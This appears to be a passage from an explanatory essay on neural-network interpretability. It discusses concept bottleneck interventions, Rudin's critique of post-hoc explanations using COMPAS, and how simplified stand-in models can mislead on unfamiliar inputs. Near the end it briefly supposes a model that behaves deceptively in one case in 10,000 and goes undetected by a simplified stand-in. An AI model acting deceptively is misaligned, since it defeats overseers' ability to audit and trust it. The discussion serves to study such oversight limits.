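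An ordinary network that recognised animals became more accurate when it received the correct concept values. On two collections of chest X-rays, networks that decided whether there was any finding didn't benefit from the correct values of 13 more specific labels, even though those labels should be very informative about the answer. Laguna and colleagues suggest that the networks may not rely strongly on these concepts. Another possible explanation is that the concept detectors were poor. On one of the X-ray collections, they ranked a random positive image above a random negative one only 74% of the time.

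The effect of an intervention also depends on the distance $d$. Correct concept values helped the animal network with Euclidean distance, but slightly reduced one measure of its accuracy with cosine distance. A failed intervention is therefore weak evidence that a network ignores a concept.

Laguna and colleagues also retrained the layers above the edit so that correct concept values would improve the predictions. This worked well, even on the X-rays. But the retrained network may use the concepts only because of the extra training, so we can't infer from its response how the original network made its decisions.

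A post-hoc bottleneck seems easier to test, because an analyst can directly replace its concept scores. On the X-rays, replacing them with correct values slightly improved predictions, made no difference or made them worse. In an artificial dataset with an incomplete concept list, correct values made predictions worse, possibly because they lacked the leaked information that the final layer relied on. Adding a residual predictor slightly improved average accuracy but did not significantly change how much correcting the concepts affected performance.

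That last result is almost built into the design. With a residual predictor, the class scores are $Wc + Ra$ plus constants. Replacing the concept scores $c$ with corrected ones $c'$ changes the class scores by

$$W(c' - c)$$

which doesn't depend on $R$. The residual predictor keeps using the original activations and takes no account of the correction. If a doctor tells the model that an apparent bone spur is an artefact, $Ra$ may still count the bone spur as evidence. *Concept Bottleneck Models* gives this as a reason why nobody can cleanly change a single concept in a model with such a side channel.

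Models with similar accuracy can also respond differently when their concepts are corrected. *Concept Bottleneck Models* tested this on a model that grades knee X-rays, replacing the three-layer network on top of the concepts with a linear layer. The accuracy of both the grades and the concepts stayed about the same, but correcting the concepts improved the grades less. The researchers couldn't explain why.

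These corrections change the bottleneck, so they show how the bottleneck uses its concepts. They reveal nothing about the head that it replaced.

*ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) measures fidelity and faithfulness separately for concepts in photographs of the retina. The researchers hid parts of each image and trained a surrogate to predict how the concept scores would change. The surrogate was most accurate for concepts from MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in medical images, with an R-squared of 0.85. But concepts from a vision-language model were more faithful for blood vessels. The ranking therefore depended on which property they measured, although this surrogate imitates concept scores instead of a diagnosis.

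### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that no one should rely on a separate model to explain decisions such as those about bail or medical treatment. An explanatory model that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, so people can't trust its explanations or the original model.

An analyst can reduce this problem by running both models on the case at hand. If their outputs differ, the explanation is clearly inadequate. But Rudin also objects that, even when the outputs match, the explanatory model may use completely different features from the original model.

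The example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that they depend on race, even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

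A small example shows how this can happen even when the linear model includes the right variable. Suppose a program gives people under 25 a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0. In the data, half of group A is aged 20 and half is aged 40, while everyone in group B is 30. The linear model

$$\hat{s} = 2 - 0.05 \times \text{age} - 0.5 \times (\text{1 if in group B, otherwise 0})$$

reproduces every score exactly. It also suggests that belonging to group B lowers the score by half a point, although the program never looks at the group. The group term makes up for the linear model's inability to represent the sudden drop at 25. A 30-year-old from group A would expose the error, because the linear model predicts 0.5 and the program gives 0.

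Concept readouts have the same risk. If the network's response to a concept is curved, or depends on another concept, the readout may assign part of that response to a concept the network does not use.

Rudin prefers to use a model that people can understand in the first place. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. This is harder with photographs, where the readouts described earlier often lose several points of accuracy when they use only a few concepts.

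*Model-Agnostic Linear Competitors* (Rafique, Wang and Lin, 2019) uses linear models to make the easy decisions and leaves the rest to the original network. Each class has its own linear score. If the score of class $k$ exceeds every other score by at least a threshold $\theta_k$, the linear model picks that class. Otherwise, the network decides. With scores of 5, 3 and 1 and a threshold of 1.5, the linear model picks the first class, because it leads by 2. With a threshold of 3, the input goes to the network. When the linear model decides, its scores are the actual reason for the decision. The inputs left to the network get no explanation, and they are likely to be the difficult ones.

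### Inputs unlike the test data

High agreement on one set of inputs may not carry over to another. In the example with beds and pillows, if the two concepts differ in 2% of photographs, the readout that uses the wrong concept agrees with the network on the other 98%. In a collection where the concepts differ in 40% of photographs, the same two models agree on only 60%.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small language models on sequences of nested brackets to predict which type of bracket closes an earlier one. They then simplified the vectors that determine which earlier brackets the models attend to.

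A simplified model that kept only four dimensions of these vectors agreed with the original nearly 100% of the time on bracket patterns that had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. Anyone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

A simplified model can also be more accurate than the original. In another test, Friedman and colleagues made the model attend only to the bracket it had ranked highest. This version matched the original on new patterns, but it was slightly more accurate on sequences nested more deeply than any in training, where the original got about 75% right. So a simplified model that matches the original on one kind of unfamiliar input may not match it on another.

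They found a similar gap in models trained to complete Java code. Agreement between the original and simplified models was lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go, though not on Java code with deeper nesting. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. Simplifying one component reduced agreement on such words to 75% for Java and to as low as 61% for an unfamiliar language.

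One likely reason is that a simplification keeps the features that vary most in the data used to build it. A feature that varies less may hardly matter in that data but be essential on other inputs. Friedman and colleagues simplified parts of a network instead of fitting a readout of human concepts, so their numbers don't apply directly to concept readouts. But a concept readout is also fitted to one set of inputs, and a sparse readout drops concepts that contribute little on that set.

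This matters particularly for rare behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* asks whether researchers who find no "deception circuits" in a simplified stand-in can declare the original model safe. If the original behaves deceptively in one case in 10,000, a stand-in that never does so can agree with it 99.99% of the time.

Explanations sometimes transfer between models. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2025) uses two smaller language models to compute explanations of GPT-4o's behaviour, and reports over 90% fidelity compared with explanations computed from GPT-4o itself. The method first checks whether a smaller model is a suitable stand-in for the task. The comparison measures how well the smaller model replaces GPT-4o, but it doesn't test whether the explanations from either model correctly describe what happens inside GPT-4o.

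### Forecasts without a mechanism

A defender of linear readouts can accept these objections and still argue that predicting what a network will do may not require knowing how it does it. If a readout matches the network on 950 of 1,000 randomly chosen new inputs, its agreement on further inputs of the same kind is probably within about 1.4 percentage points of 95%, whether the network uses beds, pillows or something else.

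Rudin's proposed name for such models, "summaries of predictions" instead of "explanations", suits this use. A summary can still be important, because if a program gives one group higher risk scores than another, the difference affects people even if the program never uses group membership. Readers would be wrong only if they concluded that removing group membership from the program's inputs would remove the difference.

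A readout also puts an upper limit on how much of a network's behaviour can't be predicted from the known concepts. If it matches 95% of decisions on new inputs, the concept scores contain enough information to predict at least about 95% of them. But some of this information may be unrelated to the concepts' names, as the results on meaningless concepts show.

A mismatch between the linear model's output and the network's can reveal more about the network than a match. If two photographs have the same correct concept labels but the network gives them different scores, it must be responding to something the labels leave out. When the two models' outputs match, the analyst still has to change the concepts separately to find out which ones the network uses.
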